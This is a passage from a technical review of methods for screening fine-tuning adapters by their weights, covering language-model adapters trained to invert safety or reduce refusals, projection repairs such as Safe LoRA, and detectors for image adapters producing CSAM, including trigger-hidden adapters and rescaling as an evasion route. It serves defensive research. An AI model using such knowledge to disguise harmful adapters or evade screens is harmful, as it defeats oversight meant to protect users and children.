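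| Inverted helpfulness | 6 | Preference training with swapped labels, 50 to 2,000 steps |
| Steered toward fewer refusals | 6 | Calculated from the model's internal states, without training |
| Steered toward agreeing with the user | 4 | Calculated from the model's internal states, without training |
| From an earlier pilot | 4 | Preference training |

Paul described each adapter by the size and shape of its weight differences and by the cosine similarity between its strongest output directions and those of an average healthy adapter. A logistic regression on these features reached an AUC of 1.00 in distinguishing every pair of the four groups (healthy, inverted-harmlessness, inverted-helpfulness and refusal-steered). The direction features had the most influence, with coefficients averaging ten times those of the shape features and 30 times those of the size features.

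The hardest pair to tell apart was inverted harmlessness and inverted helpfulness, because those adapters shared a training method and all its settings. Query matrices alone gave an AUC of 0.50, value matrices alone gave 0.83, and both together gave 1.00. Paul also looked for the main directions of variation in the complete weight differences of the preference-trained adapters. The largest accounted for 20.6% of the variance, separated the two objectives perfectly and had almost no relation to training time. Training time appeared in the second direction, so it explained less of the variation than the objective did.

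The AUC of 0.00 mentioned earlier came from a detector trained on the other adapters and tested on the steered ones. A steered adapter changes each matrix in roughly one direction, but the detector had learned only the pattern that training produces, in which the change is spread over many directions. Paul recommends a separate detector for each training method, plus a general anomaly detector for unknown methods.

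Paul then gave the models Qi and colleagues' 330 harmful instructions. The inverted-harmlessness adapters complied with 26.6% on average and the healthy ones with 11.2%. Over the 24 healthy and preference-trained adapters, the rank correlation between the detector's score and harmful compliance was 0.72. (A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the adapters in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.)

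That correlation is weak evidence that the detector measures severity. Its scores clustered near 0.001 for healthy adapters and near 0.999 for altered ones, so it was in effect a yes-or-no classifier. With 10 healthy and 14 altered adapters, even a score with only two possible values would reach a rank correlation of 0.85 if every altered adapter complied more often than every healthy one.

Within the inverted-harmlessness group, the Frobenius norm ranked the adapters by compliance almost perfectly, with a correlation of about 0.99. Longer training increases both the norm and the harm, so the norm could help a provider roughly gauge severity once it knows the type of change. But a provider that trained the adapters would already know the number of training steps.

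### Objective or training method?

All the healthy adapters came from supervised training, and all the working altered ones came from preference training. The main comparison therefore confounds the training objective with the training method, and the perfect AUC could simply mean that the detector distinguishes preference training from supervised training.

The missing control is a set of adapters made by preference training on the same pairs with the correct labels. If the detector grouped them with the healthy adapters, it would be responding to the objective, and if it grouped them with the altered ones, it would be responding to the training method. Adapters made by supervised training on the rejected answers would also test this. They matter more for screening personal adapters, which usually learn from a user's history by supervised training, as in Tan and colleagues' experiments.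 Paul's collection has no supervised adapters with a harmful objective.

The first control could be surprisingly difficult for Paul's features. For one pair of answers, the loss in direct preference optimization is

L = −ln s(βm), where s(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

Here m is the tuned model's preference for the "better" answer over the other, minus the original model's preference, and β is a constant. At the start of training m is zero, and the gradient of the loss is −(β/2) times the gradient of m. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of m and therefore of the gradient. Because B starts at zero, two runs with the same seed and data but opposite labels would have weight differences of ΔW and −ΔW after the first step. As explained earlier, features like Paul's can't distinguish the two. Later steps break the symmetry, but nobody has measured how quickly.

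The detector may also have partly learned to recognize seed 42, because Paul used that random seed for the preference training but gave the healthy adapters various seeds. Seeds can affect the weights substantially. *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of only 0.424 between adapters for the same model and task when their seeds differed.

The comparison between the two inverted objectives avoids both problems, but its adapters are far from independent. Within each objective they differ mainly in training time, so an adapter trained for 300 steps may be in the detector's test set while similar adapters trained for 150 and 600 steps are in its training set. The harmlessness and helpfulness pairs also contain different conversations, so a detector could separate the groups by subject matter without detecting the swapped labels.

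The test set for that comparison had only five adapters. If three were of one kind and two of the other, a useless score would rank them perfectly one time in ten. The test of healthy against altered adapters used 11, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the result, but only about three of them were healthy. A detector that flags none of three healthy adapters could still have a false-positive rate as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 healthy adapters with no false alarms.

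### Projecting onto the alignment update

An auditor without labeled adapters can compare ΔW with a weight change whose effect on safety is roughly known. Developers of open models often publish both the finished chat model and the version from before instruction and safety training. Subtracting one from the other gives, for each matrix,

V = W(aligned) − W(unaligned)

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, use V to repair adapters after training. They assume that an update which preserves safety will stay close to the output directions that V uses. The exact projection onto those directions is V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, but they mostly use a version that is about 250 times faster to compute:

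C = VVᵀ/‖V‖

where ‖V‖ is the Frobenius norm. They then calculate the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers. If it falls below a threshold τ, they replace ΔW with CΔW. A screen could use the same similarity as a warning sign without changing the adapter, and *Safe Pruning LoRA* (2025) similarly treats the distance between an update and its projection as a measure of lost alignment.

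The method worked very well as a repair in Hsu and colleagues' tests. GPT-4 graded answers to harmful requests from 1 (safest) to 5, and the original models scored 1.06 and 1.10.

| Model | Training data | Harmfulness with LoRA | After Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100 harmful examples | 4.66 | 1.06 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 2.63 | 1.30 |
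| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 2.25 | 1.09 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 100 harmful examples | 4.64 | 1.10 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 1.65 | 1.27 |

On the mixed data, Hsu and colleagues projected only about 11% of the layers in Llama-2 and 35% in Llama-3, and the models kept nearly all of their improvement in summarizing.

But the repair may work by shrinking the whole update rather than by selecting its safe part. C multiplies the part of ΔW along each output direction of V by σ²/‖V‖, where σ is V's singular value for that direction. Over d output directions, these factors average ‖V‖/d. If a typical entry of a 4096 by 4096 V is 0.001, then ‖V‖ is about 4 and the average factor is about 0.001, so most of the update disappears. The results on purely harmful data fit this explanation. After Hsu and colleagues projected every adapted matrix, Llama-2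 matched the original model almost exactly, with 3.03% harmful compliance for both and conversation scores of 6.34 and 6.31. Scaling down the same matrices by the same amount, without using V's directions, would show whether the directions matter.

The similarity score isn't affected by shrinkage, but it depends on how an update is spread across V's output directions and how uneven V's singular values are, so a threshold for one model may be meaningless for another. For example, if V has two output directions with singular values of 3 and 1, C weights them in a ratio of 9 to 1. An update that is equally strong in both directions has a similarity of (9 + 1)/(√2 × √82) = 0.78. An update entirely in the weaker direction has a similarity of 1, because C changes only its length. The exact projection doesn't help when V is square and has full rank, because it is then the identity matrix and every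 update has a similarity of 1.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado retested the method on their sequentially trained adapters, using the faster formula and a threshold of 0.5. The averages below cover three task orders.

| Model | Harmful compliance, original | After the three tasks | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5.8% | 38.3% | 20.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 52.1% | 69.6% | 72.4% |

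Projection removed about half of the increase on Llama, but the model then refused 43.7% of harmless requests that look dangerous, up from 11.1%. Projection didn't help on Mistral at that threshold. In a separate run on one task order, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado raised the threshold to 1.0, which projects every matrix, and Mistral's harmful compliance fell from 77.5% to 50.4%. This is close to the original model's rate, as expected if projection erased the update. They didn't measure how well the projected models still did their tasks.

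They also replaced only the 10 of 128 matrices with the lowest similarity. If low similarity marked the matrices that had damaged safety, replacing them should have noticeably reduced harmful compliance. Llama's harmful compliance fell only from 38.3% to 36.5%, and Mistral's rose to 74.7%. Ten matrices may be too few to matter, but the result does not support using the score as a screen.

*CSULoRA* (2026) replaces the hard projection with a gradual one that keeps the part of the update inside V's dominant directions and weakens the rest. It still treats those directions as representing safety, although V also contains everything else the model learned between its two published versions, including how to hold a conversation and follow instructions.

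### Comparing an adapter with a harmful one

A more specific reference is the weight difference of a model deliberately made harmful. Weight arithmetic treats such differences as vectors that one can add to a model, subtract from it or compare with one another. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, built two "danger" vectors by supervised training on about 3,000 unsafe examples each, and a "safety" vector by preference training on safe answers. Adding more of a danger vector to the original model made it steadily less safe, and adding more of the safety vector had the opposite effect.

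They then trained LoRA adapters on harmless data and measured how far the weights had moved along each vector. With Δθ for all of an adapter's weight differences joined into one vector, the measure is

p = (Δθ · V)/‖V‖

where V is now the danger or safety vector. For Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 harmless instructions from a dataset called Dolly, p rose steadily along both danger vectors and stayed near zero along the safety vector. Meanwhile a separate model's safety rating of the answers fell from about 5 to below 1. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in all six combinations of three models and two datasets. More data also meant more drift. When they increased the number of Alpaca examples from 3,000 to 50,000, p rose from about 8 to 12 along one danger vector and the safety rating fell from 3.8 to −0.3.

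However, the rating did not fall in proportion to the drift. On Qwen, p had already reached about 6 when the rating was still 4.0, and most of the collapse in the rating came later, while the drift was slowing. A threshold on p would have to be close to the value at which the rating collapses, which may differ between models.

The rise in p could also come from longer training or from the training method, which would be less worrying. Since p grows with the length of Δθ, longer training raises it whenever the two vectors have anything in common. The danger vectors also came from supervised training, like the harmless adapters, while the safety vector came from preference training, so objective and method are confounded, as in Paul's experiment. A third vector, from supervised training on safe answers to the same requests, would show how much of the drift is specific to danger.

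Another experiment by Wang and colleagues gives better evidence that the vectors carry information about safety. They calculated the small weight change that each harmless training example would cause and scaled it to length one in every matrix. Each example's score was its change's alignment with a danger vector minus its alignment with the safety vector. They then trained separate models on five sets of 1,000 examples, from the highest-scoring to the lowest. On Qwen with Dolly data, the models complied with 71%, 29%, 10%, 7% and 3% of harmful requests. The training method and number of examples were the same each time, so neither can explain the decline. Compliance fell at every step in 10 of 12 such tests.

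Without the scaling, short answers got high scores whatever their effect, and the highest-scoring set no longer did the most damage. A screen for adapters should probably also scale each matrix before comparing it with a danger vector. But Wang and colleagues scored training examples, using model states chosen for their sensitivity. They did not test whether the same comparison can rank finished adapters from different users.

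Finished adapters may be hard to compare in this way because similar training doesn't guarantee similar weights. *Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026) reports near-zero cosine similarity between two independently trained adapters for math word problems. A harmful adapter could also be almost perpendicular to a danger vector and pass the screen. The provider can reduce this risk by building several danger vectors from different data and seeds, using the same training recipe as its users' adapters. The danger vectors must also come from the same base model, since *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* found an average similarity of about 0.001 between adapters for different base models. *Watch the Weights*, discussed below, avoids reference vectors by starting from the strongest directions of ΔW itself, but the auditor must then work out what those directions mean.

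### Whether safety has its own place in the weights

Safe LoRA relies on the idea that safety occupies particular directions in the weights. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this on five Llama and Qwen models. They trained each aligned model once on math problems and once on harmful answers, then measured how much of each update lay in the leading directions of the alignment update V. With P for the projection onto the k strongest output directions of V, that share is

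E = ‖PΔW‖²/‖ΔW‖²

Harmful training and math training put about the same share of an adapter in the supposed safety subspace, and random directions gave the same result. If the subspace were specific to safety, the two shares should have differed. This is evidence against screening adapters by measuring that share.

For both kinds of training, the leading directions affected behavior somewhat more than random ones. Keeping only the part of an update that lay in the leading directions preserved more of the accuracy gained from math training and more of the harm from harmful training. On Llama 3.2 1B, keeping the strongest three quarters of the directions gave a harmfulness score of 3.66, compared with 3.56 for random directions and 4.07 for the complete update. When Ponkshe and colleagues trained models on a mixture of math and harmful examples and removed the leading directions, accuracy and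 harmfulness fell together.

To check whether the safety directions might be somewhere else, the team also compared the dominant directions of pairs of updates, using an overlap measure that is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. Two random 16-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space have an expected overlap of 0.004. All pairs overlapped more than chance, but the math and harmful updates overlapped most. The harmful and alignment updates overlapped less, although they ought to share any safety directions. The findings held when the team used preference training for the safety-tuned model.

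These results are stronger evidence against repairing adapters by projection than against detecting harmful ones, because a repair has to separate harm from usefulness, while a detector can use any pattern that distinguishes harmful adapters from others. Both of Ponkshe and colleagues' measures also ignore sign, so they give the same value for an update that strengthens alignment and one that reverses it. Wang and colleagues' p does depend on the sign, so it could carry information that these tests leave out.

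*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that safety training with LoRA changed the weights in directions almost perpendicular to those the original weights use most, with similarities typically below 0.1, compared with more than 0.4 for full fine-tuning. This suggests that a developer can add safety as a fairly separate patch. But the comparison is with the original weights, not with the updates that users' data produces, so the result doesn't directly contradict Ponkshe and colleagues.

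Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, defend the idea of a small safety-sensitive region but define it differently. They look for directions in which a small change to the weights greatly alters the model's probabilities for safe answers. The Fisher information matrix F measures this sensitivity, and for a small change the expected damage is about

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

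Their theory also explains why harmless training can seem safe at first. The first steps may avoid the sensitive directions, but the training path then curves toward them, and its movement along them grows at least as fast as t², where t is training time. Damage grows with the square of that movement, so early in training it grows at least as fast as t⁴, and doubling the time could multiply it by 16. The proof assumes that the original model is already optimal on safety and that the path curves toward the sensitive directions. The slow start and sudden collapse in Wang and colleagues' experiments are compatible with this theory.

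To turn this into a score, Springer and colleagues used random projection to compress each matrix's weight difference to 4,096 numbers and estimated F from 100 safe answers. The provider would run the base model once to get F and could then score each adapter from its weights alone. They tested the score on seven datasets and two models. With full fine-tuning, training on risky financial advice or bad medical advice produced scores about as high as training on openly harmful data, while ordinary harmless data produced much lower scores. Training on a set of Alpaca examples chosen for their similarity to harmful data also damaged safety, but its score did not stand out.

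With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness, so the best evidence for a measurable safety region doesn't extend to the kind of personal adapters a provider has to screen. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new strong directions that make the original model's F less relevant.

Inspecting a model's internal states instead of its weights doesn't necessarily reveal whether its refusals have weakened. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured the "refusal direction", the average difference between a model's internal states on harmful and harmless prompts. On Mistral, ordinary task training and training that included examples of refusals turned this direction by similar amounts, leaving cosine similarities to the original of 0.737 and 0.718. Yet the model given ordinary task training complied with 69.6% of harmful requests, compared with 1.0% for the model trained with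 refusals. An activation probe that measured only the distance from the original direction would have given the two models similar scores.

### Calibrating on measured compliance

A provider could learn a safety direction from behavior instead of choosing one in advance. It would train several hundred adapters on varied, harmless histories with its usual recipe, measure how often each complies with harmful requests, and fit a model that predicts this rate from ΔW. It should also measure refusals of harmless requests, so that the screen doesn't flag an adapter as dangerous when it only reduces unnecessary refusals. Han and colleagues predicted an adapter's accuracy on science questions from its weights, which suggests that weights can predict this kind of graded behavior, but no published study appears to have tried this for refusals.

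The provider can also reduce the number of damaged adapters by changing how they are trained. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 stored examples to each task and trained the model to keep its original output scores on them. After three tasks, Llama complied with 4.9% of harmful requests instead of 38.3%, and refused harmless ones about as often as before. The method preserves the original model's bad behavior as well as its good behavior. Mistral complied with 52.1% of harmful requests before any of this training and still complied with 46.7% afterward.

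## Screening image adapters for prohibited content

Sites that host image adapters face the closest existing problem to screening personal adapters at scale. They hold very many small files built on a few base models and must decide which to block, but generating a sample image to test for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) can itself be a crime.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, explains in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that UK law has made it illegal to create or possess CSAM in any context, so developers have had to test their models indirectly. New measures will let the government authorize a few organizations to test models directly under strict conditions. The government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes a new offense covering AI models optimized to create CSAM, so the adapter file itself can be illegal.

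Suriyakumar and colleagues cite a US clearinghouse that received 4,700 reports of AI-generated CSAM in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. The figure for 2025 was more than 1.5 million, according to Zewe's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*.

Hosting sites can't rely on uploaders' descriptions to find adapters that produce prohibited content. For *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, a team at AISI collected the public records of 63,288 image adapters from one large site. Only 21% of the records described the adapter's training in detail, and uploaders can write anything in those descriptions. The AISI team therefore examines only the weights, whereas Suriyakumar and colleagues prefer to run the model on random noise. The two studies seem to disagree about how far a site can rely on the weights.

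### Running the model on random noise

Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove some of it at each of several dozen steps. They work on a compressed version of the picture, which a separate decoder turns into pixels at the end. Gaussian probing, a method from Suriyakumar and colleagues, starts from the same kind of noise but doesn't use the decoder or a prompt.

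The method passes m noise samples through the adapted model for T steps and records the activity H of a chosen inner layer each time. The adapter's features are the average

Φ(ΔW) = (1/mT) Σⱼ Σₜ Hₜ(ΔW, νⱼ)

where νⱼ is the j-th noise sample. A linear classifier learns from labeled adapters which averages go with harmful training data.

For a small update, the shift in activity is approximately

H(ΔW, ν) − H(0, ν) ≈ J · vec(ΔW)

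where vec(ΔW) lists all the changed weights and J holds the layer's sensitivity to each of them. If the sensitivity is 0.1 for one weight and 5 for another, changes of 3 and 1 shift the activity by 0.3 and 5. A classifier that sees only the weights has to learn such differences from examples.

The method takes much more computation than reading a file. With 1,024 noise samples and 30 steps, screening each adapter takes 30,720 passes through the model. Suriyakumar and colleagues could have searched for inputs that reveal more than random noise does, but they decided against it because such a search might find inputs that generate CSAM, and a court might treat the search as an attempt to generate it.

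Developers often train an image model's text encoder, which converts the prompt into numbers, as well as its image network. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the smallest of the three base models in the study, probing both parts caught 28 percentage points more of the adult-content adapters than probing either part alone. A weight-only screen should also cover both.

### What the controlled adapters showed

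Suriyakumar and colleagues first trained 1,000 harmless adapters on seven image collections and 1,000 adult-content adapters on three. They randomized each adapter's rank, learning rate, number of steps and other settings so that these would not reveal its class. For comparison with the probe, they built a weight-only classifier that compresses each layer's weights to 256 numbers by random projection. Both methods separated the two classes almost perfectly on all three base models.

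These scores probably measure something broader than the ability to produce adult images. Each adapter was trained for 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 steps. If the team drew these numbers evenly, about a quarter of the adapters had a single training step, which is too little to specialize a model in anything, yet an almost perfect classifier must have recognized most of those too. As with the failed backdoors in Lelle's experiments, the weights seem to retain traces of the training data whether or not the adapter has learned to use it. That fits the team's definition of a harmful adapter, which depends on its training data, but it makes a flag weak evidence of what the adapter can do.

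A harder test left one harmless and one adult collection out of the training data. The weight classifier did better than the probe on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev, but worse on SDXL. Suriyakumar and colleagues attribute the weight classifier's advantage to dataset identity, meaning the peculiarities of a particular image collection. To support this explanation, they trained classifiers to tell pairs of collections apart. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev, classifiers trained on the weights could tell even two harmless collections apart, while the probe hardly could.

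This argument is not conclusive. The pair test shows that the weights contain information about the collection, but not that the harmful-content classifier relied on it. Knowing the peculiarities of the training collections should also help little with collections the classifier has never seen. On SDXL, the probe also carried some information about the collection, and it generalized better than the weights.

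### Update size as a shortcut

The training settings of adapters on public sites are not randomized. Suriyakumar and colleagues downloaded about 500 harmless and 500 adult-content SDXL adapters from Civitai and found that the creators of the two kinds train them differently.

| Median setting | Harmless | Adult content |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 32 | 64 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| Training steps | 1,616 | 1,776 |

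All three differences tend to make the adult adapters' updates larger. The weight classifier, the probe, and a classifier given only the Frobenius norm of each layer's update performed about equally well on this sample. The weight classifier could therefore have been partly measuring update size, which an uploader can change.

To test this, the team trained both classifiers on the original adapters and then rescaled every layer's update in the test adapters to a norm of 1. The weight classifier's AUC fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while the probe's rose from 0.924 to 0.943. The weight classifier had evidently relied in part on the size of the updates, but it kept most of its ability to rank the adapters. The extent of the drop is uncertain because the reported margin on the lower score is ±0.095, which puts its upper end, 0.927, above the original score.

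The rescaling changes the model, although Suriyakumar and colleagues describe it as leaving the adapters' function intact. It gives strong and weak layer updates the same strength, and the team does not report whether the adapters still worked afterwards. The probe's stability is therefore a result about classification, and is little evidence of whether an uploader could disguise a working adapter this way.

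An auditor can also defend against rescaling simply by rescaling the calibration adapters in the same way before training the classifier. The classifier then can't rely on an adapter's size, so rescaling an adapter can't help it evade detection. Suriyakumar and colleagues don't report testing this.

### Reading the subject from the strongest direction

The AISI team instead uses u₁, the output direction of the strongest channel in each weight difference. Rescaling a layer does not change u₁.

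The earlier case for u₁ assumed that an adapter's update is essentially one term, γwaᵀ, with w as the subject's direction. The way training works gives a reason to expect this. At each training step, an error signal g arrives at a layer's output, and ordinary gradient descent changes the layer's matrix by −ηgxᵀ, where x is the layer's input and η is the learning rate. Pictures of one subject should push the output in a common direction w, so the signal at step t is

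gₜ = λₜw + ξₜ

where λₜ is the strength of the common part and ξₜ is whatever is peculiar to that picture. Adding up the steps gives

ΔW = −ηwaᵀ + E

where a is the sum of the inputs weighted by λₜ, and E collects the peculiar parts. The common parts reinforce one another, while the peculiar parts should largely cancel. If the largest singular value of E is a fifth of the common term's, the bound used earlier puts u₁ within 15 degrees of w.

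The main test used 957 harmless adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 in seven categories, including faces grouped by apparent age, animal genera, birds, scenes and textures. Each adapter had one subject, and the team randomized its rank, learning rate and optimizer. A logistic regression on u₁ identified the category with an average AUC of 0.976, compared with 0.986 for the team's version of Gaussian probing.

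The weight-only screen was better at age, animal genera, objects and land cover, and the probe was better at birds, scenes and textures. Combining them raised the AUC to between 0.993 and 0.995. The gain is clearer in how often each method picked the right category, which averaged 74% for u₁, 82% for the probe, and 88% to 90% for the combinations across the seven areas. One successful combination averages the two classifiers' probabilities. A hosting site could run the weight screen on every adapter, since it takes little compute, and add the probe where it has enough compute.

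The AISI team also compared u₁ with other features of the same adapters. In this comparison, u₁ scored 0.979.

| Feature | Numbers per adapter | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm of each matrix | 16 | 0.850 |
| Eight largest singular values of each matrix | 128 | 0.959 |
| u₁ of each matrix | 12,480 | 0.979 |
| First three left singular vectors of each matrix | 37,440 | 0.985 |

The right singular vector, which describes the input cue, scored only 0.822, as the theory suggests it would. The score of 0.850 for size alone is more surprising, because the team had randomized the settings that normally determine size. Some subjects may require larger changes than others. The number of training steps may also explain the score, since every adapter trained for 100 passes through its images, and categories with more images per adapter would have had more steps. The team did not test for this.

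### Why the two studies disagree about weights

The apparent conflict comes mostly from the choice of features. Random projection preserves the size of an update. If two updates point in the same direction, (0.6, 0.8), but one is three times as large, projecting them onto (1, 2) gives 2.2 and 6.6. A classifier can use that difference, but it can't get it from u₁, which is the same for both updates. When the AISI team equalized the norms of its age adapters, the AUC stayed at 0.992.

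Under the linear approximation above, doubling a small update doubles the shift in activity, so an update's size can affect even the probe. The probe's stability under rescaling is an experimental finding on one sample.

The collections also differed in whether settings were correlated with content. On Civitai they were, so a classifier could do better by learning the settings. The AISI team had removed that correlation before training its detector, so its results don't show how u₁ would perform on platform adapters, where the correlation exists. Because u₁ is a direction, it carries no information about an update's size, but it might reflect which training software or base model variant the uploader used. Testing u₁ on Suriyakumar and colleagues' platform sample would help settle the question, but nobody has published such a test.

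An earlier study shows why using the same training settings for every adapter isn't enough either. In *Towards weight-space interpretation of Low-Rank Adapters for Diffusion Models*, Duszenko and Bielak (2025) trained 160 adapters with identical settings, half on explicit anime and manga images and half on ordinary concepts from ImageNet, a large collection of mostly photographic images. A classifier using the raw weights of one layer distinguished the two groups with 98% accuracy. Size differences due to the settings can't explain this result, but the classifier may have detected anime rather than explicit content, because the adult adapters had learned drawings and most of the harmless ones had learned photographs. Duszenko and Bielak also picked the layer that did best in the evaluation, which probably raised the score somewhat.

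### Testing for content against recipe

A detector can separate its two groups of calibration adapters by any difference between them, such as the training recipe or the source of the images. An auditor therefore needs evidence that it responds to the prohibited content itself. The studies suggest several tests for this, but each can miss something.

| Test | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
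| Predict the training settings from the detector's features | AUC well above 0.5 | Settings that nobody recorded |
| Train a classifier on update sizes alone | It does about as well as the detector | Shortcuts unrelated to size |
| Equalize update sizes in the test adapters | The detector's AUC falls | Shortcuts unrelated to size |
| Leave whole sources out of the training data | The detector's AUC falls sharply | Habits shared by all sources of one class |
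| Compare only adapters with the same settings | The detector's AUC falls toward 0.5 | Differences outside the matched settings |

The AISI team tried to predict rank, learning rate and optimizer from u₁ and got AUCs of 0.51, 0.55 and 0.43, close to chance. u₁ predicted the subject of the same adapters with an AUC of 0.95. Trying to predict the settings is an informative test only when they vary independently of the content. On a platform where adult adapters tend to have higher ranks, a feature that depends only on content would still partly predict rank.

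Detection was worse when the training data left out a source. The AISI collection included birds from two independent image datasets, so the team trained a bird detector on one and tested it on the other. The AUC was 0.77 in one direction and 0.85 in the other, compared with 0.957 when the detector was trained on both. The detector had learned something about birds in general, but part of its high score depended on having seen the same source in training. The other subject categories each came from a single dataset, so the headline figure of 0.976 may be inflated for the same reason. This doesn't apply to the age adapters, because all the faces came from one dataset and the source therefore can't separate the age groups.

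The last test in the table would suit a platform that has training records. An AUC is the share of pairs, each with one harmful and one harmless adapter, in which the harmful one scores higher, with ties counting half. The auditor can therefore calculate it using only pairs with the same rank, learning rate and software. Suppose three harmful adapters have ranks of 64, 64 and 32, three harmless ones have ranks of 64, 32 and 32, and a detector uses only the rank as its score. Its AUC is 0.67 over all nine pairs, but 0.5 over the four pairs with equal ranks, because every comparison is a tie. Neither study reports this calculation. Only 21% of adapters carry detailed records, so matched pairs would be scarce for some settings, though an auditor can read the rank from the file itself.

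A provider that trains its own calibration adapters can also deliberately pair settings with content. It would give harmful adapters high ranks and harmless ones low ranks in the calibration set, and reverse this in the test set. A detector that relies on rank would then score below 0.5. A detector that relies on content would still separate harmful adapters from harmless ones, although it might lose some accuracy.

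### Training on harmless substitutes

A team that is not allowed to create or hold illegal adapters still needs labeled examples. The AISI study used a proxy label, a lawful attribute related to the prohibited one. The proxy was the apparent age of the people in harmless, computer-generated face images, sorted into child, youth and adult. A detector trained on u₁ separated the three groups with an AUC of 0.993, compared with 0.967 for the team's version of the probe. When the team trained adapters on mixtures of adult and child faces, the detector's score rose steadily with the share of child faces (a rank correlation of 0.94), although its training data included no such adapters.

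A useful screen should also avoid flagging unrelated adapters. The team applied the age detector to 627 adapters for subjects such as birds and textures, and none received a probability above 0.7 for any age group. The true rate of such confident flags for adapters of this kind is therefore probably below 0.5%. The average highest probability was 0.367, barely above the 0.333 that a three-way classifier would give if it assigned equal probability to each group. The detector also confidently flagged none of 100 adapters for ordinary people without age labels, but with a sample that small, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

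The detector probably gives unfamiliar adapters low-confidence scores because their directions have little in common with those it has learned. This is acceptable if the adapters are harmless, but a harmful adapter with an unfamiliar direction could get a similar score and pass.

The team also tried novelty detection, which looks for unusual adapters without labels. Its AUC was 0.96 for textures and 0.92 for scenes, but 0.49 for age, which is about chance. Textures differ visibly from everything else in the collection, while an adapter trained on children's faces looks much like any other face adapter. A site therefore can't avoid the labeling problem by flagging unusual adapters.

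The team also made 60 adapters whose age-related subject appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. A detector using u₁ identified the hidden age group with an average AUC of 0.83, and 0.96 for the child group. Chance for an AUC is 0.5, as the team's control with shuffled labels confirms, so the average is well above chance. The paper mistakenly gives chance as 0.33, which is the accuracy of guessing among three groups. However, the detector was trained on other adapters with hidden subjects, and the team does not report how well one trained only on openly labeled adapters would do.

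Apparent age is also only one part of the prohibited category. An age detector would flag an adapter made from a family's holiday pictures, and the AISI team trained no adapters on sexual content. A site could flag a file only when a second detector, for adult content, agrees, but an adapter trained on both attributes might have a leading direction unlike that of an adapter trained on either one alone. The team reports no test of this. It also found two moderately effective evasion techniques and withheld their details, so its robustness results do not cover every attack.

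### Results on illegal adapters

Suriyakumar and colleagues are the only group here to report results on actual CSAM adapters. Authorized organizations held these adapters throughout, and the researchers did not possess or train any, or handle the underlying images. The researchers compared the CSAM adapters with about 1,000 harmless and adult-content adapters from Civitai.

| Base model | CSAM adapters | Noise samples per adapter | Share caught | Lowest true rate compatible with this result |
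|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 512 | 100% | 85% |
| SDXL | 34 | 512 | 100% | 92% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 4 | 100% | 96% |

The last column is a 95% confidence limit and assumes that the adapters are independent examples. If a few people made most of them, the real uncertainty is greater. The 100% accuracy that Zewe reports for identifying such models is the share of CSAM adapters caught and doesn't account for false alarms. The probe wrongly flagged under 1% of harmless adapters on the first two base models and 4.21% on FLUX.1-dev. It also flagged roughly 2% to 4% of adult-content adapters. Some of those may have been trained on illegal images, so the true false-positive rate for that group is unknown.

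The weight classifier did much worse here, with AUCs between 0.68 and 0.87. It had thousands of input numbers and as few as 18 examples of the target class, so its low scores reflect the size of its input more than what the weights contain. The AISI team's detector for harmless subjects reached about 0.87 with three adapters per category and 0.97 with 80, which suggests a better weight feature could work with small samples.

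The perfect catch rate is in doubt mainly because the CSAM adapters came from different sources than the others. If those sources also differ in training software or base model variant, the probe could be detecting an adapter's source rather than its content. It identified CSAM adapters more reliably than it separated adult from harmless ones, even though CSAM and adult content should be the hardest pair to tell apart. The CSAM adapters may closely resemble one another, but a source effect would produce the same pattern. Suriyakumar and colleagues withhold details about these adapters to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot check. They did not repeat the rescaling test on this group or run a test with one source left out. They present the result as evidence that the classes are separable in their data, not as a forecast of performance in use.

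In *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models*, Budd, Joshi and colleagues (2026) propose combining several kinds of evidence, including the weights and the path from noise to image, again without producing a picture. They have not yet tested the combination in controlled experiments.

### From image adapters to personal language adapters

If a provider trains every personal adapter with the same rank, learning rate and software, a detector can't use those settings to tell prohibited adapters from harmless ones, but the size of the weight update can still mislead it. If training makes the same number of passes through each user's history, a user with 960 items gets many more training steps than one with 56, and probably a larger update. A detector calibrated on prohibited adapters with long histories and harmless ones with short histories would learn to flag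 heavy users. The provider should therefore match the two groups by history length.

The AISI team's adapters each had one subject, which is when a single strongest direction works best. A personal history covers many topics, so the strongest direction may reflect the user's writing style or main interest, while prohibited material appears in a weaker direction. This is another reason to keep several singular vectors per matrix, although using the first three added little on the single-subject benchmark.

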